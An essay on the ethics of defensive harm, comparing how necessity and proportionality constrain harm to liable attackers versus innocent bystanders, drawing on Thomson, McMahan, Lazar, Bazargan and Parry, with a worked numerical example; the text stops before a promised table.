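# Necessity when harming innocent people and when harming liable attackers: which standard applies to AI risk

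## Two justifications for harming people, and the conditions on each

The ethics of defensive harm concerns when one person may injure or kill another to protect somebody. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts that a person may fight off a murderer. Cases are harder when the people harmed have attacked nobody and happen to be in the way. Philosophers have studied these cases mainly in self-defence and war, but the distinction between attackers and bystanders also matters for dangerous technology, including AI, because most of the people at risk are members of the public who threaten no one.

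The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case called Grenade, in which Victor can defend himself against Andy's attack only by throwing a grenade that will harm Andy and also an innocent bystander, Billy. Suppose Andy is knowingly trying to kill Victor. Most people think Victor may harm Andy, and may kill him if necessary. Whether Victor may also harm Billy depends on how badly Billy would be hurt and what the grenade would achieve. If he may, the justification must differ from the one for harming Andy.

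People ordinarily have a right not to be injured. Andy lacks that right against a certain amount of defensive harm because he is responsible for an unjust attack. He is liable to that harm, and Victor has a liability justification for inflicting it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable, and about whether Andy forfeits a right he had or never had a right that covered these circumstances. On either account, the harm does not wrong him.

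Billy is not liable, so he keeps his right not to be harmed, and anyone who wants to justify harming him has to show that something outweighs that right. A lesser-evil justification holds that harming Billy averts a harm so much greater that it overrides his right. McMahan's *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* also lists desert and consent as grounds for harming people, but Billy has done nothing to deserve harm and has not consented to it. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, add a permission to put one's own life first, which might cover Victor even where there is no greater good. This permission is hard to limit, and critics ask why it would not also let a starving man eat a baby.

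In Trolley, the best-known case in the field, nobody is liable, so only the lesser-evil justification can apply. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson (1985) reported in *The Trolley Problem* that everyone she asked about Philippa Foot's original version, in which the driver is at the controls, thought it permissible to turn the trolley.

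Killing one person to save five prevents much more harm than it inflicts. Now suppose the trolley would sever two of a stranger's fingers, and turning it would sever one of the workman's. Turning it would still reduce the total injury, and some consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, think that is enough to justify it. But if any net reduction in harm were enough, the workman's right would add nothing, because it would protect him only when there was already reason not to harm him: doing so would do no good on balance. So anyone who thinks the right adds something must require more than a net reduction. On the more common view, as McMahan puts it, the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm inflicted.

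A wide gap is also not always sufficient. In Thomson's Transplant case, a surgeon can save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up and distributing his organs. The numbers are the same as in Trolley, but everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not do it. She argues that turning the trolley makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights, and that the surgeon's operation does not do this. Other philosophers explain the difference in other ways, but on any of these explanations, whether the harm is permissible depends on how it comes about as well as on the ratio of lives saved to lives lost.

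### What the surviving right changes

Thomson suggests that even if the engineer may turn the trolley, the workman keeps his right that he not do so, and therefore suffers "a wrong it was morally permissible to do him". She does not claim to have proved this, but she gives two reasons to doubt that he loses the right. First, turning the trolley onto him would have infringed his right to life if the main track had been empty, so anyone who thinks he loses the right must explain how the presence of five other people takes it away. They cannot answer that turning is permissible if they are using the absence of the right to explain why it is permissible. Second, if five people in need can cancel the workman's right, they must also explain why five patients do not cancel the young man's.

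The distinction between infringing and violating a right comes from Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). To infringe a right is to bring about what the person has a right against, and to violate it is to do so wrongly. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, while you are out of town. Breaking the box open infringes your property rights without violating them. Thomson argues that you had those rights all along because whoever broke in must at least offer to pay some of the cost, which they would not owe if you had no right to the box in these circumstances. The example also shows that rights differ in how much it takes to override them. Saving the child's life overrides your right to the box but not your right not to be killed, so nobody may kill you to save the child.

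Rodin (2011) illustrates the contrast with two cases in *Justifying Harm*. In one, a man kills a villain to save the villain's victim. In the other, a man rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. Nobody owes the villain or his estate an apology or compensation, but the bystander has some claim to either. Andy and Billy differ in the same way. Andy has no standing to complain about the grenade, but Billy can complain even if Victor did the right thing, and on the usual view someone owes him compensation.

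It is less clear who owes the compensation. Bazargan-Forward (2026), in *Compensation and Necessity in War*, discusses a case much like Grenade, in which a defender's bomb kills her attacker and breaks a bystander's arm. Ideally the attacker would pay, since he made the bomb necessary, but he is dead. The next candidate is the defender, because she shifted part of her own misfortune onto someone uninvolved in the conflict. One might object that the defender is also a victim of bad luck, so the whole community should share the cost. Bazargan-Forward replies that if nobody can make the community pay, the defender and the bystander should at least split the cost, which leaves the defender owing half. *Compensating beneficiaries*, on military intervention, likewise holds that compensation is still owed when harm has a lesser-evil justification, though the intervening side need not be the one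 to pay it.

Some theorists reject this picture because they hold that rights have their exceptions built in, so no infringement is ever permissible. Bazargan-Forward also notes a theory, due to Walen, that replaces the idea of infringement but still gives the victim a claim to compensation. This weakens the argument from compensation, because if the theory is coherent, a debt to Billy is consistent with his right having survived but doesn't establish that it did.

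Whether Billy may fight back is even more contested, though Andy clearly may not. Suppose the workman in Trolley could stop the engineer from diverting the trolley by blowing up the switch, which would kill the engineer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people think the workman may do this. McMahan thinks he may not kill the engineer but may save himself by harmlessly jamming the switch. Helen Frowe argues that he may not do even that, because morality cannot both require the engineer to turn the trolley and permit someone to prevent it.

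### Two limits and two comparisons

Narrow proportionality forbids harming a liable person more than that person is liable to be harmed. If Angela is about to slap Victoria over some spilled tomato juice, and Victoria's only defence is a flamethrower, Victoria must take the slap, because Angela is liable to some harm but nowhere near that much. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable, and that limit depends on how much good the harm achieves.

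The proportionality limit is much stricter for harm to Billy than for harm to Andy. It seems proportionate for Victor to do Andy more harm than Andy threatens to do him, but harm to Billy is proportionate only if the good Victor achieves considerably exceeds it. If the grenade would save Victor's life but kill Billy, using it is disproportionate however guilty Andy is. If it would only break Billy's arm, using it is probably proportionate.

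Numbers and side effects also count differently. In Rodin's example, fifty villains attacking one victim would each be liable to be killed, just as one would. Nor does it affect a villain's liability that he is a famous surgeon on whom five other lives depend. When the person in the way is a bystander, all of that goes into the calculation. (McMahan thinks numbers must matter somewhere even among the liable. He believes the Falkland Islands belong to Britain, but if keeping them had required killing 100,000 Argentine soldiers, he would call the war clearly disproportionate.)

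The two limits can also apply to one person. If stopping Andy takes more harm than he is liable to, then on McMahan's view the excess is justified only if it has a lesser-evil justification, just as it would need one if it fell on Billy.

An act can stay within both limits and still be wrong. Tomlin (2020), in *Distributive Justice for Aggressors*, gives the simplest example. Someone can fend off an attacker only by inflicting 20 units of harm, which is proportionate, so he may do it. Then a new option appears that works just as well and inflicts 10. Inflicting 20 is still proportionate, but 10 of those units are now gratuitous. The necessity constraint rules this out because it forbids inflicting harm when a morally better way of reaching the end is available. McMahan lists the factors that determine which option is better as the chance of success, the burden on the defender, side effects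 on others and the harm to the attacker. How to combine these is a further problem. Tomlin points out that the constraint applies to lesser-evil justifications as well as to liability ones.

We test whether a harmful act is proportionate by comparing it with doing no harm and letting the threat run its course, and whether it is necessary by comparing it with the other things the defender could do. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) illustrates this with four options: A, which harms nobody, and B, C and D, which inflict different amounts of harm. Testing proportionality takes three comparisons, since each harmful option is compared only with A, but testing necessity takes six, since every option is compared with every other.

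The difference matters for bystanders. Lazar imagines a defender who is protecting ten people, including himself, and can shoot the attacker in the arm or the leg. Either shot will stop her and hurt her equally, but the shot at the leg may also hit a bystander. That risk could well be proportionate to saving ten people, but it is still unnecessary, because the shot at the arm would save them without endangering the bystander.

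In another of Lazar's cases, by contrast, the defender's act passes the necessity test but is disproportionate. An attacker is about to break the defender's wrist. The defender is standing on a pressure pad. If he keeps his foot down, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, a different dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is his least harmful option, so it is necessary. It is still disproportionate, because preventing a broken wrist does not justify putting someone in hospital for a year. The proportionality test compares an act with doing no harm, even when the defender cannot avoid doing harm.

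That baseline is a simplification. McMahan once thought it was enough to ask what would happen if the agent did nothing to prevent the harm. He now thinks no single formula is likely to identify the right comparison every time, because of Ben Bronner's work on cases where the same harm has several independent causes.

### The legal defence with the same name

In criminal law, "necessity" is a defence, which McMahan warns against confusing with the necessity constraint. A defendant who pleads necessity argues that breaking the law as she did was the only way to prevent a greater harm. Her plea has the form of a lesser-evil justification, except that in principle it may succeed even when the harm prevented is only slightly greater than the harm caused. The necessity constraint is a condition that a justification has to meet, and the legal plea is itself subject to it. Someone who smashed the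 drug box to save a child's life when the key was hanging beside it would violate the constraint, because the damage was needless.

Writers on the law of war also confuse necessity with proportionality when they call unnecessary suffering "disproportionate". McMahan's counterexample is a soldier fighting for an unjust cause who is about to kill 1,000 people on the other side. Two weapons would stop him equally well, but he would soon recover from one, while the other would leave him in pain for life. Lifelong pain for one attacker is not disproportionate to saving 1,000 lives, so using the crueller weapon is wrong only because the milder one is available, which makes the extra suffering unnecessary.

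### The question, and the order of judgment

Everyone in this debate agrees that harming Billy is harder to justify than harming Andy, but it is less clear whether the necessity constraint itself is stricter for Billy, and if so, why. Perhaps the test is the same for both and only the weights differ, so that a broken arm counts for more when it is Billy's. This would explain why it can sometimes be right to harm the innocent person instead of the attacker. Tomlin describes a victim who can save herself either by killing her attacker or by scratching a bystander, and thinks necessity requires the scratch. Alternatively, innocence might change the test itself, by affecting which alternatives count, how much cost Victor must accept to spare Billy, or whether Victor's earlier choices count against him. The weights view treats an injury to Andy and an injury to Billy alike once they have been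 adjusted to the same figure, but if the test changes, Billy may still have an objection that Andy lacks.

Either way, someone judging Victor's claim that he had to throw the grenade should first sort the people it would harm into those who are liable and those who aren't, because the limit on each injury depends on this. The judge then identifies the options Victor really had, such as using a pistol, perhaps, or running away, weighs the harms in each, and asks whether any was morally better than the grenade. If none was, the good achieved must still exceed the harm to Billy by enough to be proportionate. Tomlin reverses these last two steps, discarding disproportionate options before comparing the rest. On Lazar's version of the test, the order doesn't affect the verdict provided at least one option is proportionate, since the pairwise comparison already includes that option. On McMahan's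 version, the judge must not skip the proportionality step, because McMahan compares only different ways of reaching the same end, and letting Andy's attack succeed is not one of them. Finally, Victor doesn't know that the grenade will stop Andy or that Billy is within range, so the judge must repeat the comparison using probabilities instead of outcomes.

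## Sorting those who would be harmed into liable and not liable

Andy and Billy are easy to sort, since Andy is trying to commit murder and Billy just happens to be nearby. People who threaten somebody's life without being at fault are harder. Philosophers test their theories of liability on four people, each of whom will kill an innocent victim unless someone kills them first:

- The attacker is trying to murder the victim out of jealousy.
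- The driver looks after her car and drives carefully, but she loses control of it through no fault of her own and is about to hit a pedestrian.
- The homeowner has heard that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she takes aim at him in what she reasonably believes is self-defence.
- The falling person is tumbling down a well after the wind blew her in. She will crush the man at the bottom unless he vaporises her with his ray gun.

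### Four tests of liability

On Kimberly Ferzan's culpability account, a person who poses an unjust threat is liable only if she is to blame for it. Only the attacker is liable on this account, because the driver and the homeowner acted reasonably on the evidence they had, and the falling person isn't acting at all. Critics find this too restrictive. Many people think the pedestrian may blow up the car to save her own life, which is hard to explain if the driver has kept her full right not to be killed.

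Thomson's causal account makes all four liable. According to Thomson, the falling person has no right to kill the man in the well, so she has a duty not to, which she will breach by landing on him even though she can't help it. Because she will violate his right unless he kills her, she has no right that he not kill her. Critics reply that falling stones have no right to kill people either, and nobody thinks stones violate rights. Thomson could restrict her view to moral agents, who sometimes fail in their duties without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch he promised to attend. Frowe's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is harder to answer. Someone who maliciously blocks a victim's escape from a fire is surely liable to defensive harm. If only the causal role matters, someone who blocks the exit innocently is liable too, which Thomson denies.

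McMahan and Michael Otsuka base liability on moral responsibility, which a person can have without being blameworthy. The driver knew that even careful driving sometimes kills people, and the homeowner knew that she might be aiming at an innocent man. Both risked someone else's life, and when such a risk goes wrong, it is fairer for the person who took it to bear the harm than for the person she endangered. The falling person took no such risk. Otsuka therefore gives her the same status as a bystander, so on his view the man in the well may not shoot her.

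Much depends on what counts as a gamble. Suppose a terrorist has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan thinks the caller is not liable, because he had no reason to suspect any danger. But anyone's phone could be rigged, just as anyone's car could skid, so the caller and the driver seem to differ only in the size of a very small risk. It is odd that this should settle which of them the victim may kill. Lazar raises a different problem, which is that the pedestrian could also foresee that a car might hit her. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers this by moving the accident to a poor village where cars rarely appear. The driver's chance of hitting somebody there is much greater than any one villager's chance of being hit, so the villagers have taken no comparable gamble. (Bazargan now publishes as Bazargan-Forward.)

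Ferzan also points out that the homeowner risks her own life if she doesn't shoot. Bazargan replies that risking one's own life is different from shifting the risk, for one's own benefit, onto someone who may be innocent. This reply is weaker if the homeowner has good evidence that the man at the door is about to murder her child. Parents are plausibly required to protect their children from murderers, and it seems unfair for her to lose her rights by doing what she had good evidence was her duty.

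Quong's moral status account separates the driver from the homeowner by asking whether each treats others as if they lacked rights that they in fact have. The homeowner does, because shooting the twin would be justified only if the twin had lost his right not to be shot. The driver doesn't, because Quong thinks the benefits of careful driving are great enough that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. David Clark objects that people can also become liable through other kinds of mistake, such as wrongly thinking that nobody is within range. He also objects that someone who pleads necessity by mistake, wrongly believing that harming her victim is the lesser evil, isn't denying the victim's rights and so would escape liability on Quong's test.

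| Account | Attacker | Driver | Homeowner | Falling person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Causal | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Moral responsibility | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Moral status | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |

On all four accounts, the attacker is liable and Billy is not, because Billy threatens nobody. The accounts differ on whether people who pose a threat without being at fault are liable. Even if such a person is not liable, the victim doesn't always have to submit. If people may put their own lives first, as Quong believes, the man in the well may fire his ray gun, and by the same reasoning the falling person may shoot back.

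The accounts also assume that a liable person must be threatening to violate somebody's rights. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) argues that acting wrongly all things considered is enough for liability. This would explain how someone can be liable for attacking a victim who has consented to the attack.

### Partial liability

*Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014) proposes that a person is liable to the harm she threatens multiplied by her degree of responsibility for it. A murderer is 100% responsible and the falling person 0%. For illustration, Bazargan assumes that people like the driver are between 5% and 10% responsible. Bazargan rejects what he calls the simple account, on which the driver, if liable at all, is liable to whatever harm is needed to stop her. He considers this draconian because it treats a blameless driver like a murderer whenever only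 killing her would stop her.

Suppose the driver is 5% responsible for the death she threatens. She is then liable to as much defensive harm as a fully culpable person who threatens something a twentieth as bad as death, such as a broken wrist. Nobody may kill a person to stop them from breaking someone's wrist, so the driver is not liable to lethal force. But if a careful driver's load of explosives is about to kill twenty people, Bazargan concludes that she is liable to lethal force, because 5% of twenty deaths is one death.

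Bazargan still thinks the pedestrian may kill the ordinary driver, and justifies the harm beyond the driver's liability as the lesser evil. At first, this justification seems to fail. Suppose full culpability makes a person liable to ten times as much harm. The driver is then liable to ten times 5%, or half, of the harm of death. If death would cost either woman 60 years of life, the driver is liable to lose 30, and the other 30 need a lesser-evil justification. If that requires averting ten times the harm inflicted, killing the driver would have to save 300 years of life, and the pedestrian has only 60 to lose. Even with half that ratio, it would have to save 150 years.

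Bazargan proposes discounting the excess harm. Someone has to die, and the driver is partly responsible for this and the pedestrian isn't, so it is fairer for the driver to die. On the figures above, the 30 years would have to count as six or fewer, since ten times six is 60. Bazargan doesn't put a number on the discount, and a fivefold reduction is a lot to justify by 5% responsibility.

Some philosophers, including Uwe Steinhoff, doubt that liability and lesser-evil justifications can be combined in this way. One objection is that Bazargan counts the driver's responsibility twice, first in setting her liability and then in discounting the rest of the harm. Bazargan replies that whichever woman dies will unfairly suffer more than she is liable to. If the pedestrian dies, there is a second unfairness, because she suffers while someone more responsible goes free, and the discount reflects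 only this second unfairness.

McMahan judges harm beyond an attacker's liability by the same standard as harm to a bystander. So if a defender may harm both people, she may inflict both harms on the attacker instead when that would work equally well. But McMahan notes that the extra harm might be a means of stopping the attacker, whereas the bystander would have suffered it only as a side effect, and many philosophers think harm is harder to justify when it is a means.

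Quong rejects the idea that less blameworthy attackers are liable to less force. In one of his examples, Dave and Eric are about to commit identical violent muggings, but other people have mildly coerced Eric into his. Quong finds it implausible that Dave's victim may use more force than Eric's. He thinks the permissible amount of force depends on how important the threatened right is.

The best argument for partial liability comes from cases with several drivers. Suppose several careful drivers independently lose control and head for the same pedestrian. Almost everyone thinks she may not kill them all to save herself. This is hard to explain if each driver is fully liable, because then killing any of them wrongs nobody. McMahan suggests that each death leaves a "residual injustice", since the driver bears more than her fair share of the harm, and that these injustices add up. Bazargan replies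 that someone who is liable to the whole of a harm suffers no injustice when it falls on her. If the drivers are only partly liable, killing each one infringes a right, and after a few deaths the infringements outweigh the pedestrian's life. Partial liability also explains why a dead driver's estate might be owed compensation.

On Bazargan's view, the victim's conduct also matters. If the pedestrian knew she was crossing a dangerous road, she may be almost as responsible as the driver. A third party then has no justification for killing the driver and must let the harm fall on the pedestrian.

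### Members of a group

Liability justifications apply to people one at a time, as McMahan emphasises, so it is a mistake to treat an entire army, company or population as liable because some of its members are. McMahan thinks that even some soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, such as child soldiers, may bear little or no responsibility for the threat they pose.

People can become liable for what others do, but only through something they did or agreed to. Suppose a gang's lookout sleeps through an entire bank robbery. The robbers are about to kill a witness, and a passer-by can scare them off only by shooting the lookout. Bazargan has argued that the lookout is liable even though he contributed nothing, because he joined the plan. Similarly, if twenty conspirators push a boulder off a cliff onto somebody, each is responsible for the whole murder, even if fewer could have moved it.

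Liability is less clear when people make small contributions without a shared plan. Several writers hold that civilians on the unjust side of a war contribute too little to be liable to lethal force. A case called Bathtub casts doubt on this. A man holding his victim down in a bath offers a $20 reward for helpers, and 110 people each pour in a litre of water, though 100 litres would be enough to drown her. No single litre makes a difference, but it seems that the victim may still kill one of the helpers if that is necessary to escape. The case gives no reason to think that the helpers' neighbours, who poured no water, are liable.

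### People who consent and people who benefit

Some of the people an act endangers have agreed to the risk, so they are neither attackers nor plain bystanders. Valid consent waives a person's right against the harm they agreed to, so that harm does not wrong them. McMahan places such harms under narrow proportionality, and the limit is the amount of harm the person agreed to.

In *Intervention and Consent*, Parry (2025) describes a rescuer who can free five kidnapped people only by throwing a grenade that endangers a bystander. If the bystander is willing to take that risk for the captives' sake, the risk to him counts for less against throwing the grenade, which may be enough to make the rescue proportionate. His agreement covers only himself, so a second bystander who hasn't agreed would keep her full protection.

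Consent doesn't count if it rests on coercion or false beliefs, and often there is no way to ask for it. Drawing on work by Massimo Renzo, Parry sketches an order in which to look for substitutes. A rescuer who can't get explicit consent should first look for past consent or refusal, such as an unconscious patient's tattoo refusing blood transfusions. If there is none, the rescuer should consider what the people would say given their values. The rescuer may rely on the fact that they haven't refused only if this too is unknown.

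Other people are endangered by an act that also benefits them. On the common view, the engineer may not turn the trolley to save two of a stranger's fingers if the workman would lose one of his. But turning it would seem perfectly reasonable if all the fingers at stake were the workman's own. McMahan holds that harming someone can be proportionate when it spares the same person an only slightly greater harm, but that the same harm might be disproportionate as a means of giving someone else even a vastly greater benefit.

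This point is easy to overextend. Some writers on humanitarian intervention argue that soldiers may expose the civilians they are rescuing to more risk than other civilians, because those being rescued stand to benefit. *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* (Eggert 2018) rejects this "Beneficiary Principle", arguing that standing to benefit does not weaken a person's protection in a way that permits greater risk. Bowen's *Humanitarian Intervention, Other Defense, and Consent* allows interveners to put more risk on beneficiaries than on themselves, but only if the beneficiaries consent. Those who refuse should be treated like bystanders who do not benefit from the intervention.

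A civilian killed by a rescuer's bomb differs from the workman who loses one finger instead of two, because she is dead and other people got the benefit. But her prospects may have been better with the intervention than without it, so McMahan's point may still be relevant to her. Her expected benefit is not consent, though, since a patient can refuse a life-saving transfusion that would benefit him. Similarly, members of the public who may gain from AI as well as being endangered by it have not thereby consented to the danger.

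### When people refuse protection

Refusals also affect which benefits count in favor of an act, because some of the people it would save may not want it done on their behalf. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, argues that benefits to people who validly refuse protection should not count.

In Parry's first Elevator case, an attacker is sawing through the cable of an elevator with one passenger inside. A rescuer could shoot the attacker, but the passenger is committed to non-violence and refuses. Many people think the rescuer must then hold her fire, even though shooting the attacker would not wrong him. Parry's explanation is that liability only removes an objection to killing. There must also be a positive reason to kill, which would normally be the good of saving the passenger, and the passenger has the authority to rule that reason out. (Parry allows that preventing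 injustice might be reason enough for a minor harm, such as spraining the attacker's wrist.)

Lazar objects that a person's life remains valuable whatever he says, so anyone may protect it. Parry replies that this would also permit doctors to force a transfusion on a competent patient.

If there are five passengers in the elevator and only one wants help, the rescuer may shoot despite the other four's refusal, because saving one willing person is enough to justify killing a liable attacker.

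The result changes when the rescue would kill a bystander. Suppose the rescuer has only a grenade, which will kill both the attacker and a bystander, and that killing one bystander is proportionate only if it saves at least five people. If four of the five passengers refuse, their lives no longer count toward justifying the harm. The rescuer would then be killing one bystander to save one passenger, which is disproportionate. Parry requires that the benefits to those who consent, or at least do not refuse, be sufficient by themselves to justify all the morally weighted harm. The test is whether the act would still be permissible for the sake of everyone else if the refusers did not exist.

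This can give a minority a veto. Suppose four passengers want the rescue and only Rafi refuses. The count falls from five to four, which is below the threshold, so the rescuer must let all five die. Rafi's scruples seem to lead to the deaths of the other four. One might argue that Rafi has a duty to consent, since people have duties to carry out easy rescues, and that a refusal he had no right to make has no effect.

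Parry accepts that Rafi may have to use his body or property to save others, such as by pulling them out of a shallow pond. But he denies that Rafi has any moral reason to let the rescuer count his survival as a justification for killing a bystander. Parry's test gives this some support. If Rafi had taken the stairs, the other four would have been in the same danger, and on the assumed ratio the rescuer would not have been permitted to kill the bystander to save them. Critics can reply that Rafi didn't take the stairs, and that the grenade would save five lives.

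The veto matters only when the numbers are close to the threshold. With a hundred passengers and the same five-to-one ratio, ninety-five could refuse and the rescuer could still throw the grenade.

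## Comparing the options when harms carry different moral weight

Once we know who is liable, we can compare the defender's options. The obvious rule is to do the least harm that will stop the attack. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar starts from this rule and revises it in stages to account for bystanders, incomplete evidence and options that may not work.

### From least harm to a trade-off

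A necessity test has to count harm to everyone. In Lazar's example, a defender could shoot at the attacker's arm or leg, and the shot at the leg was unnecessary because it endangered a bystander. The simple rule leaves out the bystander because it counts only harm to the attacker. That suits a criminal court, which has to decide whether the defendant had a defence to harming one particular person.

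Harms to attackers, bystanders and defenders can't all count equally. Suppose a defender can stop an attacker by shooting him in the arm or the leg. The shot at the leg would slightly injure both the attacker and a bystander, but these two injuries together are smaller than the one the attacker would suffer from a shot in the arm. If we just add up the harm, the defender must shoot at the leg and hurt the bystander to spare the attacker a worse injury. Lazar thinks this is clearly wrong. A case called Ledge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports a similar point about the defender's own injuries. The defender can save his life by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm. A broken leg is worse than a broken arm, so if the two counted equally he would have to jump. If he may push instead, as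 seems right, the attacker's broken leg must count for less than his own broken arm.

Lazar therefore compares options by their morally weighted harm. He gives an injury less weight than its severity alone would warrant if the victim is a liable attacker, and more if the victim is a bystander. The laws of war contain an extreme version of this weighting. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to choose, among targets of similar military value, the one that will cause the least harm to civilians, so injuries to soldiers count for nothing in that comparison.

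Lazar's next repair is to judge necessity by what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would have believed, rather than by all the facts. Suppose a defender shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier. Or suppose he aims at her leg and the bullet severs an artery and kills her, when a bullet to the head would by a fluke have lodged in her skull without killing her. Given all the facts, he had a less harmful option both times, but on Lazar's standard both killings meet the necessity requirement. The standard also disregards good luck. If he throws a grenade when he could have shot the attacker, and her body happens to shield the bystander from the blast, the throw was still unnecessary, because on his evidence it was far more dangerous than the shot.

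Lazar prefers to judge necessity by the defender's evidence because, in almost every real case, some perfectly placed shot would disable the attacker without killing her. If the full facts settled what was necessary, lethal defence would almost never be permissible, which he calls "a very short route to pacifism". He argues that the factual standard is less useful for people who want to know whether defensive killing can be justified, though he does not claim that it is wrong. Since a defender can seldom tell from his evidence exactly what an option will do, he has to compare risks of morally weighted harm.

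So far the rule assumes that every option has the same chance of working. Suppose the defender can shoot the attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or disarm her, which will break one of her ribs but has only a 0.5 chance of saving him. Either might work, and disarming her does less harm, so the rule requires him to disarm her. It would still require this if disarming her had only a 0.1 chance of saving him, which in effect gives the defender's life no weight.

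We could count an option only if it has a reasonable chance of success, but any particular figure would be arbitrary. A more promising rule lets the defender seek the best chance he can get by proportionate means, then requires him to do the least harm consistent with that chance. This lets him shoot. But it also lets him shoot when disarming the attacker has a 0.85 chance of success, so that he kills her instead of breaking her rib to improve his odds by 0.05. The rule also does little to protect bystanders. Suppose a defender is protecting himself and one other person, and the attacker will grab a bystander as a human shield as soon as he starts shooting. The shooting may still be proportionate, and then any improvement in the odds, however slight, is enough to make it necessary. Treating "similar" chances as equal, as the laws of war do, leaves the same problem at the boundary of what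 counts as similar.

Lazar concludes that no threshold works and that the defender has to weigh the two considerations against each other, comparing the options in pairs. An option fails if there is a less harmful alternative and the extra harm the option averts does not justify the extra weighted harm it inflicts. The harm averted includes any harm the defender would suffer by using the alternative. If disarming the attacker is certain to work but will break the defender's arm, he has to ask whether saving his arm justifies killing her instead.

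Lazar (2013) states the standard more plainly in *Necessity and non-combatant immunity*, with three conditions. The harm must help advance the goal. Every less harmful option must have a lower chance of success. And the difference in chances must be important enough to justify the difference in harm. If a certain amount of harm has a 0.8 chance of succeeding and half as much has a 0.3 chance, inflicting the full amount is necessary only if the extra 0.5 chance justifies the extra harm.

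### What the test rules out

Lazar illustrates the test by reducing each option to two numbers, the weighted risk of harm it inflicts and the weighted risk of harm it averts. The defender faces one of two choices:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inflicts 10, averts 10 | Inflicts 11, averts 10 |
| B | Inflicts 10, averts 10 | Inflicts 15, averts 14 |

In choice A, option 2 inflicts one more unit of harm and achieves nothing by it, so everyone would call that unit unnecessary. In choice B, option 2 averts four more units than option 1 but inflicts five more, so one of the extra units it inflicts isn't offset by any harm averted. Lazar argues that this unit is unnecessary in much the same everyday sense.

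Option 1 breaks even in both choices, which is enough for it to pass, even when the victim is a bystander. A lesser-evil justification requires the harm averted to be substantially greater than the harm inflicted, and the weighting already includes this requirement. If harm to bystanders counts triple, an option that inflicts 10 weighted units on a bystander does only about 3.3 units of actual harm and averts 10, three times as much.

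More than one option can satisfy necessity. In another of Lazar's examples, a defender can shoot his attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her by breaking her arm, or do nothing. Shooting her is the most likely to work, while beheading and disarming her have equal, lower odds. Beheading her is unnecessary because disarming her works just as well and does much less harm. Disarming her satisfies necessity because a broken arm is a small harm compared with a fair chance of saving a life. Shooting her also satisfies it if the better odds justify killing her. The defender may then choose either, and can accept the lower odds if he hates the thought of killing anyone.

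The same arithmetic explains why a necessary harm is normally also proportionate. Usually the defender can refrain from harming anyone, which inflicts no harm and averts none. Compared with that option, a harmful option passes the necessity test only if it averts at least as much weighted harm as it inflicts, which is what makes it proportionate.

Lazar thinks a disproportionate option is also unnecessary even when every option harms somebody, as long as one of them is proportionate. In his pressure-pad case, the defender can save his wrist only by killing the attacker or putting her in hospital for a year. Now suppose that pressing harder on the pad would fire a weaker dart, which would give her a bad headache and probably save the wrist. As made-up numbers, say the year in hospital inflicts 40 weighted units of harm and averts 10, while the headache inflicts 1 and averts 8. Choosing the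 hospital over the headache inflicts 39 more units and averts only 2 more, so it is unnecessary. The same is true for any numbers on which the harsher option inflicts more harm than it averts and the milder one doesn't, because the extra harm inflicted must then be larger than the extra harm averted.

This reasoning works only if the proportionate option is the milder one. Suppose someone has only two choices, one that inflicts 10 units and averts 5 and another that inflicts 20 and averts 25. The milder choice is disproportionate, but it passes the test as Lazar words it because there is no less harmful alternative. This seldom matters, since people can nearly always choose to do no harm, but it is a reason to check proportionality separately.

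### A worked example

Gas is filling a sealed room with people inside. A rescuer can shut it off only by getting past a man standing in front of the valve, and she has time for one attempt. If she kills him, she has a 0.9 chance of reaching the valve in time. If she restrains him, she will break one of his ribs and have a 0.5 chance. These are the same odds as in Lazar's example of shooting and disarming.

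Suppose a death counts as 100 and a broken rib as 2. If the man is a poisoner who released the gas to kill the people in the room, he is liable, and harm to him is multiplied by 0.3. If he is a caretaker who wandered in and has no idea what is going on, he is a bystander, and harm to him is multiplied by 3. All these weights are illustrative, and many people would set the multiplier for killing a caretaker much higher than 3. Where a multiplier comes from and whether it is constant are further questions.

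Suppose the man is the poisoner and there is one person in the room. Killing him instead of restraining him does 98 more units of harm, which count as 29.4 after weighting. It also raises the chance of saving a life by 0.4, a benefit worth 40. This is greater than the extra weighted harm, so killing him passes.

If the man is the caretaker, the same 98 units count as 294. The benefit is still 40 for each person in the room, so killing him is necessary only if there are at least eight people. Compared with doing nothing, killing him inflicts 300 weighted units and averts 90 for each person in the room, so it is proportionate if there are at least four. With four to seven people in the room, killing the caretaker is therefore proportionate but unnecessary. The rescuer has to restrain him, even though this leaves a 50% chance that everyone in the room dies, instead of 10%.

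The test can also rule out killing the poisoner. If restraining him has a 0.85 chance of working, killing him raises the chance of success by only 0.05. With one person in the room, that increase is worth 5, far less than 29.4, so killing him fails the test. On these weights, killing him passes only if restraint has less than about a 0.61 chance of working. That roughly fits the intuitions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. People are likely to think killing an attacker is necessary if it has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 0.1 chance, but perhaps it isn't necessary if breaking his arm has a 0.7 chance.

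The following table gives the smallest number of people in the room for which killing the man meets each condition:

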